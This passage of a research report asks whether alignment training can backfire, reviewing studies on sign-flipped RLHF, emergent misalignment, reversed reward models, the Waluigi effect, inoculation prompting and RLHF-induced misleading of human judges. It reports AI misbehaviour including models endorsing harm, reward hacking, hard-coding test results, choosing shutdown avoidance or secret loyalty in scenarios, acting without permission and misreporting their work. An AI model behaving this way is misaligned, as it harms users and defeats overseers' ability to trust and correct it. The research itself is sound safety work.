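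Ziegler and colleagues' formula for the best possible model under the correct score describes a Boltzmann optimiser. Its starting distribution is the original GPT-2, its value function is r, and its optimising power is 1/β. The bug changed r to −r, so the model corresponds to the reversed agent at the railway junction.

The result was worse than using no human feedback at all, since GPT-2 alone would have continued the passages in ordinary prose. The rule about explicit content also made the result worse. Without it, reversed training would presumably have led to gloomy stories. With it, the reward model learned that explicit content was what people most wanted to avoid, so reversed training pushed GPT-2 towards producing it.

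The reward model was a very rough copy of human values. On the sentiment task, two labellers chose the same continuation out of four only 38 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random choices. So reversing even a rough copy can produce something that people strongly object to, though it can't produce the worst thing imaginable. Ziegler and colleagues call the output "maximally bad", but it was bad only by the standard of a reward model that covered short pieces of fiction.

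The implications for more capable systems are less clear. GPT-2 could not act in the world, make plans or hide what it had learned, and anyone who read one sample would have known that something was wrong. A sign error in the training of a stronger model would probably be just as conspicuous, at least early on, because the training would reward visibly bad output from the start. The danger would come from a system that could do damage before anybody looked, or from a reversal that affected only situations nobody tested. The bug reversed the aim of training but left the model fluent, which shows that a broken training process can still produce a working model. But it is a single reported bug, so it is very weak evidence of how often such bugs occur or get past the checks that developers have added since.

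### Emergent misalignment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments, first reported in February 2025, in which no sign was flipped. The researchers took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and *fine-tuned* it, or trained it further, on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security holes. The requests didn't mention security, and the answers contained only code, with no comments that might reveal the flaw.

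The model learned the task and wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, but its behaviour also changed in ways unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o score the answers for harm and coherence. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, the trained model said that AIs should enslave humans. It advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider a hitman. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. Betley and colleagues use the term *emergent misalignment* for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples.

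The rate was about 50 per cent in the later GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker OpenAI models. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, it stayed below 10 per cent throughout training.

Three control groups narrowed down the cause. One set of models went through very similar training on secure code, which rules out programming practice as such. Another learned to comply with harmful requests instead of refusing them. The third trained on the same insecure code, but with requests in which the user asked for it, for example for teaching purposes. None of the three showed similar misalignment. The third control is the most informative because the code was identical and only the reason for writing it had changed. Betley and colleagues infer that what matters is the intention that the examples imply: an assistant that secretly sabotages a stranger's program is a different kind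 of assistant from one that prepares a lesson. (*Inoculation prompting*, which asks for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model does not show it unasked, relies on a similar contrast.)

Training on data other than code can also cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and asked it to continue number sequences, then fine-tuned a model on the resulting numbers without those instructions. The sequences often contained numbers with ugly associations, such as 666 and 911. The new model also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the question had the same format as the training data. Numbers that GPT-4o had produced as a helpful assistant, or without instructions, had almost no such effect. Other researchers got misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent by training models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. Some have found the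 effect after *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in its scoring. It also appears in models that never had any alignment training.

Fine-tuning did not fully reverse the models' behaviour. GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to four questions in five, and models fine-tuned on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and without a goal. A sign-flipped AI would consistently pursue the worst outcome, whereas these models make occasional malicious remarks. The experiments are better evidence that a model's good behaviours are linked, so that training against one can weaken many, than that a model contains a value function that could be reversed.

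The emergent misalignment experiments are also not tests of a safety technique. The fine-tuned model is clearly worse than the same model without the bad data, but nobody had tried to make it safer. An alignment dataset would normally be mostly right, with some errors, and the evidence on such mixtures is mildly reassuring. Betley and colleagues cite work at OpenAI in which at least 75 per cent of the examples had to be insecure code before emergent misalignment appeared. If other kinds of data behave similarly, which is not certain, a few bad examples among many good ones would not cause emergent misalignment.

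### A villain inside the model?

Some researchers think that fine-tuning on bad examples switches on a character the model already knows. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study that first appeared in 2025, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) looked for this character with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into separate features. Feature 10 was the most effective at pushing the original model towards misalignment. In the text used to train the model, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by giving it a new personality. Wang and colleagues therefore call it the "toxic persona" feature.

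OpenAI's later paper *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that some other features also become less active in misaligned models, and that turning several of these back up can make the models behave well again. Many of the features that best restore good behaviour cause little bad behaviour when turned down in a healthy model. So losing a helpful character seems to matter as well as gaining a nasty one.

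In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues represented the difference between aligned and misaligned answers as a direction in the model's internal activity. Models trained on different bad datasets had very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. If one direction caused all emergent misalignment, developers could monitor or remove it.

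Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reproduced emergent misalignment in newer open models but dispute both explanations. In Olmo-3.1-32B, they found that the misalignment directions from training on bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3 per cent, so this attempted repair more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers.

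The researchers' explanation is that the damage spreads to whatever resembles the training data. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the training examples in the original model's internal activity. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training examples tended to get worse answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 (−1 would mean that the closest prompts always got the worst answers). Rewriting the same material in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average.

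Li and colleagues also argue that a general evil character should be evil everywhere, regardless of distance. When they instructed models to be evil, the average correlation was close to zero, but the four models they tested differed widely. The correlation was −0.66 in Olmo, practically the same as with fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Google's Gemma. A model could well have learned a character that it adopts mainly in situations like those it trained on. The results count against one universal direction and a complete change of personality, but they are compatible with a character that comes out in some contexts.

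### How robust is the effect?

Other work from 2026 also suggests that misalignment spreads unevenly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that it varies from question to question and can be partly predicted from a model's internal activity before fine-tuning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that a model trained to be a bad tutor in one subject was usually a bad tutor in others too, but that much less of the misalignment carried over to a different task, such as writing critiques.

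Researchers disagree about whether more capable models are more susceptible. The difference between GPT-4.1 and its weaker relatives suggests they are, which would mean the problem gets worse as AI improves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), however, reports no clear relationship between size and susceptibility in tests of eight open models on thirteen datasets. It could have missed a moderate trend, because the results don't show how much a model varies between training runs. Every fine-tuned model also became less coherent, and some became less competent. Some apparent malice may therefore be a general loss of ability, although the usual tests exclude answers that make no sense.

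Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained the model Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. About 40 good examples sharply reduced the misalignment rate, and the second round of bad advice hardly affected the model. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again. By contrast, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* finds that realignment on one task carries over broadly to others. Rao and colleagues' result shows that a superficial feature of the data can make a repair look much more durable than it is, but they studied only one model, so it doesn't show that repair generally fails.

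### When the judge is reversed

All these experiments damaged models that answer questions. Damage to a reward model could matter more, because developers use its scores to train other models. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested how easily a reward model's preferences can be reversed. They used two open Skywork reward models, one based on Llama 3.1 and one on Qwen3, which had originally learned from 26 million human and AI preferences.

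They fine-tuned each on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single domain, either medicine or finance. One answer in each pair was sound, and the other was harmful but plausible and was labelled as better. In one pair, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure, which came with a fever. The sound answer says a doctor should see the child that day. The answer labelled as better says there is usually no need to rush to hospital.

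Puri and Prakash trained a control group of reward models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. They then tested all the models on 799 new pairs from eight domains, including law, sport and home safety. A different language model wrote these pairs, so the reward models couldn't succeed by recognising one writer's style. Puri and Prakash also built 800 pairs around the eight open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues used.

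| Reward model and its extra training | Prefers the harmful answer: advice | Prefers the harmful answer: open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, none | 0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-based, politeness | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Llama-based, harmful medical advice | 87.6% | 16.9% |
| Llama-based, harmful financial advice | 97.6% | 36.9% |
| Qwen-based, none | 0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen-based, politeness | 7.3% | 0.6% |
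| Qwen-based, harmful medical advice | 91.5% | 23.7% |
| Qwen-based, harmful financial advice | 95.7% | 51.0% |

(Another table in the same paper gives 95.5 instead of 97.6 per cent.) Leaving out the domain used in training barely changes the result for the Llama-based model, which still preferred harmful advice in 86 and 97 per cent of pairs from the other seven domains. This is close to a complete reversal for advice, but the effect is much weaker for the open-ended questions. After training on medical advice, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 69 per cent of pairs about an unwanted husband, but in only 1 per cent of pairs about ruling the world. It seems to have learned to favour a certain kind of bad advice rather than the opposite of human values in general.

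The politeness control wasn't completely harmless either. Puri and Prakash point out that the politer answers were longer and less specific, and that the harmful answers in their test were also more reassuring. A slight preference for reassuring answers might explain the 9.5 per cent.

An ordinary quality check might not have caught the reversal. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the two reversed Llama-based models lost only 4.8 and 5.3 points overall and still did better than the untouched Qwen-based one. They lost more on the safety section, 6.6 and 11 points, but they had started at 96.3 and so still scored about 90 and 85. Scores that high would not suggest that a model prefers harmful advice nine times out of ten.

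Puri and Prakash ran the same 1,000 pairs through the language models from which the reward models had been built. Language models don't produce a score, so they checked which answer each model assigned the higher probability. For the original Llama model, this was the harmful answer in 24.8 per cent of pairs. Training it to imitate the harmful answers raised this to between 54 and 56 per cent, and direct preference optimisation, which learns from both answers in each pair, raised it to between 67 and 71 per cent. They conclude that reward models are more vulnerable, but the comparison is rough because the probability of a text is different from a judgement of its quality. The models trained by direct preference optimisation gave no misaligned answers in 800 attempts at the open-ended questions, even though their probabilities had shifted towards the harmful answers.

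The proposed internal cause has two stages. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. The score depends on the angle between this arrow and a fixed scoring direction, and is positive when the angle is below 90° and negative when it is above. In the original Llama-based model, sound answers averaged 77.9° and harmful ones 92.8°, a gap of 14.9°. Training on politeness reduced the gap to 1.2°, with sound answers still closer to the scoring direction. Training on harmful advice reduced the gap by about as much, and then a further small turn put harmful answers closer by 1.1° to 1.4°.

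The order of events supports this account. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the Llama-based model had lost most of the gap between good and bad answers, but it still preferred the sound answer in over 90 per cent of pairs. Any narrow training, even on something harmless, may therefore leave a reward model with so little separation between good and bad answers that a slight push in the wrong direction reverses their order. However, Puri and Prakash have not shown that the gap must shrink before the order can reverse. The language models trained by direct preference optimisation changed their preferences while the gap grew.

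They also did not train any language model against a reversed reward model, so the harm to later systems is an inference. That harm might be reduced because the gap between scores shrank. On average, the original Llama-based model scored sound answers 37 points higher than harmful ones, while after training on harmful advice it scored harmful answers about 3 points higher. But developers who rescale rewards to a standard spread, as Ziegler and colleagues did, would undo much of that shrinkage and keep the reversed order.

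If the inference is right, bad data could make an alignment technique backfire in this way. A developer who downloaded such a reward model and used it for RLHF would start with a language model that mostly gives sound advice and train it towards harmful advice, which is worse than skipping the safety training. The KL penalty would offer little protection, because confident bad advice is worded much like good advice.

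## Does teaching a model good values make bad ones easier to reach?

Teaching a model good values also teaches it much of what it would need to find bad ones. However, experiments do not show that value training generally makes a model more likely to behave badly.

A system that aims for kindness has to represent it in some form, and reversing the sign of that representation makes it point to cruelty. OpenAI's sign error of 2019 is an example, and Yudkowsky bases an argument about AI design on the same idea. But good and bad values could share a representation without making a reversal any more likely. Pharmacists know which doses would kill, for example, but few seem to become poisoners. Showing that value training backfires would require comparing a trained model with the same model without that training.

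### The Waluigi effect

Nardo (2023) applied the idea to language models in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*. Waluigi is the villainous counterpart of Luigi, a hero of Nintendo's video games. Nardo claims that after developers train a model to have a desirable property, it becomes easier to get the exact opposite out of it.

Language models learn by predicting text that contains honest people, liars, heroes and villains. Nardo describes a model's answer as a weighted mixture of the answers from every character who could plausibly have produced the conversation so far. On this view, training a helpful assistant gives more weight to helpful characters (luigis), but also to characters who only seem helpful (waluigis). Suppose a prompt shows a man named Bob declaring that croissants are terrible and that a patriot eats only a full English breakfast. Someone who read this on the first page of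 a novel might guess that Bob secretly loves croissants but lives under a tyranny that dictates what people eat for breakfast. Nardo thinks a language model's predictions reflect the same guess.

Nardo gives three reasons to expect that teaching a model good values makes bad ones easier to reach. First, rules tend to appear where people break them, so a forum that bans talk of pink elephants has probably had members who talked about them. Second, stories that introduce a hero usually go on to introduce a villain with the opposite traits, such as Cruella de Vil in *101 Dalmatians*. Third, most of the information in a description of a character specifies the traits, such as politeness or honesty, and very little specifies whether the character has or lacks them. Once training has found the polite, honest character, little more information is needed to specify the rude, dishonest one.

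Nardo also conjectured that long conversations would end with a waluigi, because one rude outburst rules out the polite character for good, while a rude character can always pretend to be polite. Microsoft's Bing chatbot seemed to fit this pattern. It turned hostile in some conversations and, in the examples Nardo had seen, never became friendly again. On this view, RLHF would not solve the problem, since a deceptive waluigi tells raters what they want to hear. Nardo concluded that RLHF was probably making a catastrophe more likely, and gave more credence to s-risks as well.

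Readers soon found a mistake in the reasoning about long conversations. One commenter imagined a Luigi who always answers A and a Waluigi who answers A or B with equal probability, and started with even odds between them. Each A doubles the odds in Luigi's favour, so the chance of ever seeing a B is only 50 per cent, however long the conversation lasts. Another commenter replied that a model can only use a limited amount of text. If that limit is ten answers, the probability of Waluigi never drops below 1 in 1,025, and a B must come eventually. After a run of ten As, the wait would average about 2,050 answers, and with a limit of 100 answers it would be around 10^30 (both are this report's calculations). A Waluigi who answers B less often is harder to rule out. If he does so once in 100 answers, a hundred As still leave a 27 per cent chance that the character is Waluigi. Nardo accepted that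 the change to Waluigi is not inevitable and that a model could also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word for ever.

A commenter raised a different objection to the argument about RLHF. A character who behaves well throughout training and then rants about toaster ovens would also get good ratings, but nobody worries that RLHF produces such characters. Training strengthens one character relative to another only if the two behave differently during training, and the commenter asked what would cause such a difference in the case of deceptive characters. Nardo replied by comparing RLHF to killing off the badly behaved members of a population of 1,000 characters. Suppose, with invented figures, that 600 are good, 300 openly bad and 100 secretly bad. Removing the openly bad ones raises the share of secretly bad characters from 10 to 14 per cent, but it lowers the share of all bad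 characters from 40 to 14 per cent. Nardo's comparison therefore explains how RLHF could leave only well-hidden faults, but not how it could make a model worse overall.

The point about changing signs also depends on how easily the model could play a villain before it was taught good values. The villain may be close to the trained assistant, but a model trained on the internet's fiction could already play one easily. A reply on LessWrong, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, argues that training for a simple property will not make its opposite easier to elicit if the training data already contained both. The effect is more plausible for elaborate properties that a model learns only from its developers. In the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak, for instance, users got ChatGPT to play a rebel who ignored OpenAI's rules, a part that would make little sense without the rules. But the rebel mostly complied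 with requests that ChatGPT would otherwise refuse, and a model without safety training tends to comply with them anyway.

### Models without alignment training

Emergent misalignment looks like the small push that the hypothesis describes. But it also appears in *base models*, which have learned only to predict text, so alignment training doesn't seem to be necessary for it. These models have presumably learned the difference between decent and malicious behaviour from that text, and that seems to be enough to make them vulnerable.

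Alignment training might still make the effect stronger. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a base model and its aligned version on the same bad data and comparing how much each one changes. Comparing only the rates of bad answers after fine-tuning could mislead, because a base model has no settled character and might give some bad answers beforehand. GPT-4o gave none before fine-tuning in the tests by Betley and colleagues, so its rate had more room to rise.

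### Toxic text in pretraining

Developers can also change what a model knows about bad behaviour during *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict vast amounts of text. They often filter out abusive material. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the effect of putting it back. They trained copies of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on the same clean web text and added different amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum with few rules and a lot of abuse. The posts made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the data, and the researchers trained two copies on each mixture to reduce the influence of chance.

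An automatic rater then scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 100 on 3,000 prompts from each of two standard collections, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts. Li and colleagues also tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The most effective was *steering*, which finds the directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to toxicity and pushes the activity away from them as the model writes. The table compares the models trained only on clean text with those trained on 10 per cent 4chan data.

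| Treatment after pretraining | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
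| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The models trained on 4chan data were clearly more toxic than the clean models without any treatment, but less toxic with each of the treatments. After steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan in the training data rose to 10 per cent, then increased at higher shares but stayed below that of the clean model.

The figures for strong steering exaggerate the 4chan models' advantage, because the steering damaged their ability to predict ordinary text more than it damaged the clean models'. Among models with similar damage, the 4chan models are still much better on Toxigen, but they differ little from the clean models on Real Toxicity Prompts at the higher steering strengths. The result for direct preference optimisation is more convincing, because the damage was nearly the same for both.

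Li and colleagues suggest that a model has to represent more concepts than its internal activity has separate directions for. A rare concept ends up sharing a direction with unrelated ones, so pushing against it disturbs them too. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve features, a rare feature overlapped less with the others as its share of the data grew. In Olmo-1B, simple classifiers using the model's internal activity detected toxic text about one percentage point more accurately after the model was trained on 4chan. That average gain is small, but more parts of the network also detected toxicity especially well, and steering relies on those parts.

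This is good evidence of shared representation, since developers can use a model's knowledge of toxicity to make it less toxic. Somebody could presumably also steer the model's activity towards toxicity. But the 4chan models were not clearly easier to corrupt. Li and colleagues attacked them with automatically generated prompts designed to get harmful answers. Without steering, the attack worked on 80 per cent of attempts against the clean model and 82 per cent against the 4chan model. With strong steering, it worked on 46 and 38.5 per cent respectively. There were only 200 attack prompts, so even the larger difference could be chance, but the results don't support the idea that knowing more about bad behaviour makes a model easier to corrupt.

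Adding 4chan posts helps only if the developer also applies the later treatment. A developer who skipped it would release a worse model than one who had never added the posts.

### Stories about good and bad AIs

Much of what people write about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes machines that lie, seek power or resist being switched off. Warnings about misalignment could help cause it if a model learns from such writing that AIs behave this way, and then learns that it is an AI.

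In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test this. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial news articles, research papers, stories and other documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AIs facing high-stakes decisions and choosing badly in one model's training data and well in the other's.

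The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor and can make that successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The misaligned option always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The artificial documents covered the scenarios that came from articles but not those that came from textbooks.

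| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing between the two options would score 50 per cent. A model that always picked the first option would also score 50, because the researchers averaged over both orders. The ordinary model, at 45 per cent, therefore had almost no preference, and the extra bad stories brought it to about chance without making it prefer misbehaviour. The good stories had a much larger effect, which carried over to scenarios that the documents did not cover.

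The good stories often described an AI that considers the misaligned option and rejects it, so the best-behaved model was trained on a great deal of text about bad behaviour. It still behaved much better than the model trained on almost no text about AI. If knowledge of bad behaviour were dangerous in itself, the first model should have behaved worse.

Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same *post-training*, about two million example conversations followed by direct preference optimisation. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34 per cent of the time and the model with good stories 9 per cent. The model with bad stories did better than the ordinary one, which resembles what happened with 4chan. But when the researchers added the bad stories only late in pretraining, the models were still more misaligned after post-training.

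Post-training made the best model slightly worse. In one comparison, its rate of misaligned choices rose from 9 to about 13 per cent. This is a backfire, although the model remained far better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues blame a mismatch between the safety examples in their post-training, which dealt mostly with toxic language and dangerous requests, and the scenarios, which were about deception and seeking power. That mismatch would explain how a model could lose some of what it had learned without its values reversing.

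The researchers also found that good stories do not protect a model against emergent misalignment, but this does not show that the stories make a model easier to corrupt. Training each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, so they could not repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance. Choices between two written options may also be a poor guide to what a more capable system would do over a long task.

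### Answers that alignment makes worse

Training on human preferences can improve a model on average and still make some of its answers worse. In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) counted these *negative flips*, a term from image recognition research. They started with 7-billion-parameter models, mostly Mistral 7B, that had learned from examples of preferred answers. They trained them further with either PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, or direct preference optimisation, then asked other models to judge whether each new answer was better or worse than the old one.

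In the main experiments, between 19 and 56 per cent of answers got worse. PPO still clearly helped on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, making 56 to 62 per cent of answers better and 19 to 24 per cent worse, depending on the judge. But on a summarisation task, it made 38 to 43 per cent worse and only 19 to 30 per cent better. On a Chinese dataset about responsibility and safety, for which the researchers used a different model, direct preference optimisation made over half the answers worse and fewer than 30 per cent better. In those two cases, the judges preferred the model without the preference training.

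Some flips are probably noise. A judge comparing two answers from the same model would also sometimes prefer the first, and the judges here often disagreed. One counted 56 per cent negative flips where another counted 24 per cent. A worse answer also doesn't imply worse values. One aligned model refused to list the toughest questions in the world, apparently because the request sounded risky. Another model's score on a standard test of school mathematics fell from 40 to 5 per cent. These are failures of judgement and skill, and nothing suggests that the models had begun to aim at the opposite of what people wanted.

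Much of the damage was also avoidable. FlipGuard adds a training term that pulls a model back towards its earlier version, but only on examples where the model seems to have got worse. On the Chinese dataset, according to one judge, this reduced negative flips after direct preference optimisation from 53 to 31 per cent and raised the share of improved answers from 27 to 51 per cent.

### Inoculation prompting

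In October 2025, two teams reported that telling a model to be evil during training can make it behave better, although the hypothesis might suggest that doing so is a bad idea.

*Inoculation prompting* is a technique for training a model on examples that teach something useful together with something harmful. It leaves the answers as they are and adds an instruction to the examples that asks for the harmful part. After training, people use the model without that instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues first tested this on harmless traits in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers in Spanish and capital letters, which would normally teach it to use both everywhere. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the examples, the model later answered ordinary questions in English, though often still in capitals. In another test, a model trained on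 answers that were half in Spanish and half in French replied in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time. Adding the instruction to the Spanish half reduced this to almost nothing.

They then used the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" against emergent misalignment. They tested it with insecure code, examples of reward hacking, and a new dataset of odd but innocent tastes (such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos) that also caused some misalignment. The sentence almost eliminated the broad misalignment in all three cases, but the models kept the narrow habit, so those trained on insecure code still wrote it.

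Whether the technique works depends on what the instruction says. An instruction that mentioned a subtle flaw in the code worked, but a similar one that mentioned only writing code did not, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. The technique also worked against a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The instruction only had to say that the model is evil when an unusual token appears, without naming the token.

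Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same technique in *Inoculation Prompting* and tested it on cheating in programming, flattery, abusive replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In the programming experiment, every training answer cheated by writing the expected result of the one visible test straight into the program. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the Qwen 2 base model solved more problems properly after this training than before. It had presumably learned to lay out answers as working code without learning to cheat.

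Wichers and colleagues also found a way to choose the instruction. The more strongly an instruction brings out the bad behaviour before training, the better it usually works as an inoculation. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked. In the fifth, the Qwen 2 base model did not follow any of the instructions, so the method could not rank them.

Tan and colleagues think inoculation works because it makes the bad answers less surprising. Training changes a model most when the model predicted the answers badly. Telling a model that it is malicious makes malicious answers more probable from the start, so training on them changes its general behavior less. To test this, they first taught a small model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well for inoculation as an instruction to speak Spanish. A matching experiment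 with Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect, so the explanation may be incomplete, but it fits the result from Betley and colleagues' control group, in which the user asked for insecure code.

Inoculation also has side effects and limits. Inoculated models still gave misaligned answers on rare occasions, and an instruction that merely mentioned the kind of code a model writes could bring the misalignment back. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues examined complied more with requests for the unwanted behaviour, and one of these, Qwen 2.5, also complied more with harmful requests in general. Small changes in wording mattered too. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Early results suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training. Developers can also use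 the technique only against faults they have already thought of.

Both papers tested only training on fixed examples, though Tan and colleagues cite work from the same period that found a similar benefit in reinforcement learning. In 2026, Tice and colleagues still counted inoculation among the best defences against emergent misalignment.

Inoculation is a problem for the simple version of the Waluigi effect. An inoculated model was trained on examples of bad behaviour with an explicit description of evil, so it should find the evil character easily. Yet it plays that character less often than a model trained on the same examples without the description. A model's default behaviour seems to depend on when its training implied that a behaviour was appropriate, not just on how well it knows the behaviour. The side effects better fit a weaker version, in which training can make bad behaviour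 easier to get by asking for it but rarer otherwise.

The technique worked on Spanish and capital letters, so it would presumably work on good traits too. If developers always told a model to be honest while training it to be honest, the model might learn honesty partly as a response to that instruction. This is an inference from toy traits, but it suggests that value training could achieve less than it appears to, even without reversing any values.

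### More likely, or only worse?

Value training could make a reversal less likely but more harmful when it happens. Suppose an untrained model does one unit of harm in 20 per cent of cases. Training cuts the rate to 2 per cent, but the trained model does five units of harm each time because it aims so precisely at what people care about. Average harm falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so the training is still worth having. It would backfire only if each failure became more than ten times as bad.

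Nearly all the experiments with language models measure how often the models behave badly. They provide little evidence about how much worse a reversal could get, because a model that continues a Reddit thread or picks between two options can't do much with its knowledge of what people fear. For an AI that could reshape the world, the multiplier might be far greater than ten, as Tomasik's SignFlip scenario illustrates.

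However, pretraining already teaches a language model most of what people love and fear, so leaving out value training would not keep that knowledge from it. Value training adds a goal connected to that knowledge, and a sign flip is possible only if there is such a goal to reverse. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for a system that pursues an explicit value function than for a chatbot that has learned to act like a decent assistant.

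## Can partial success hide a fault or postpone it until it does more harm?

Training can hide a fault. In several experiments, training a model to behave better left some bad behaviour in place and made it harder to find. The training usually also made the behaviour rarer, so whether it did more harm than good depends on what developers would have done if they had noticed the behaviour. The claim that safety measures can postpone a failure until it does more damage rests on a philosophical argument with some strong assumptions, and nobody has run a comparable experiment to test it.

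### What a warning is worth

Developers reward and penalise the behaviour they observe, and two models with different aims can behave identically in every case developers observe. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. As long as the coin stayed there, the agent's score did not reveal the mistake.

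A safety technique can hide a fault in a similar way, by removing bad behaviour from the situations that developers check and leaving it elsewhere. Suppose the fault will do an amount of harm L after release unless developers correct it. Without the technique they notice it with probability p, and with the technique they notice it with a lower probability q. Once they have noticed it, they correct it with probability c. The technique also prevents some harm, B, by making the model behave better. It backfires if

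(p − q) × c × L > B

The left side is the expected harm from the lost warning. If L is 100, the chance of noticing the fault falls from 80 to 50 per cent, and developers correct half the faults they notice (c = 0.5), that harm is 15. A technique that prevents only 10 units of harm is then worse than none, but one that prevents 20 is worth using. If developers would have ignored the warning, c is zero and hiding the fault adds no expected harm.

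Developers sometimes act on warnings. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. If OpenAI had trained away this behaviour in its tests but not in ordinary use, it would have seen less reason to cancel the release.

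*Alignment Backfire* (2026) compares this kind of problem to seat-belt laws, which it says move some of the risk from crash injuries, which are easy to count, to people's driving, which is harder to measure. It argues that alignment training likewise moves risk from openly harmful answers to places where developers rarely look, and that developers then treat the visible improvement as evidence of success. But a law that makes some drivers more careless can still save lives overall. The comparison describes how developers might miss a warning, but it doesn't establish whether the harm from missing it is larger than the benefit of the training.

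### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could spot a model's mistakes before and after RLHF. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers started with two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained to imitate human answers and the other to imitate correct programs, then trained both further with PPO.

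The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgements of answers to this kind of question, and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. For programming, the reward depended on passing two simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

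The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 computing students to judge the programs. They drew 250 problems for each task and did not tell the judges which model had produced each output. Judges had three minutes per answer and ten per program, and earned more when they were right.

| Task and training signal | Judges' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before → after RLHF |
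|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

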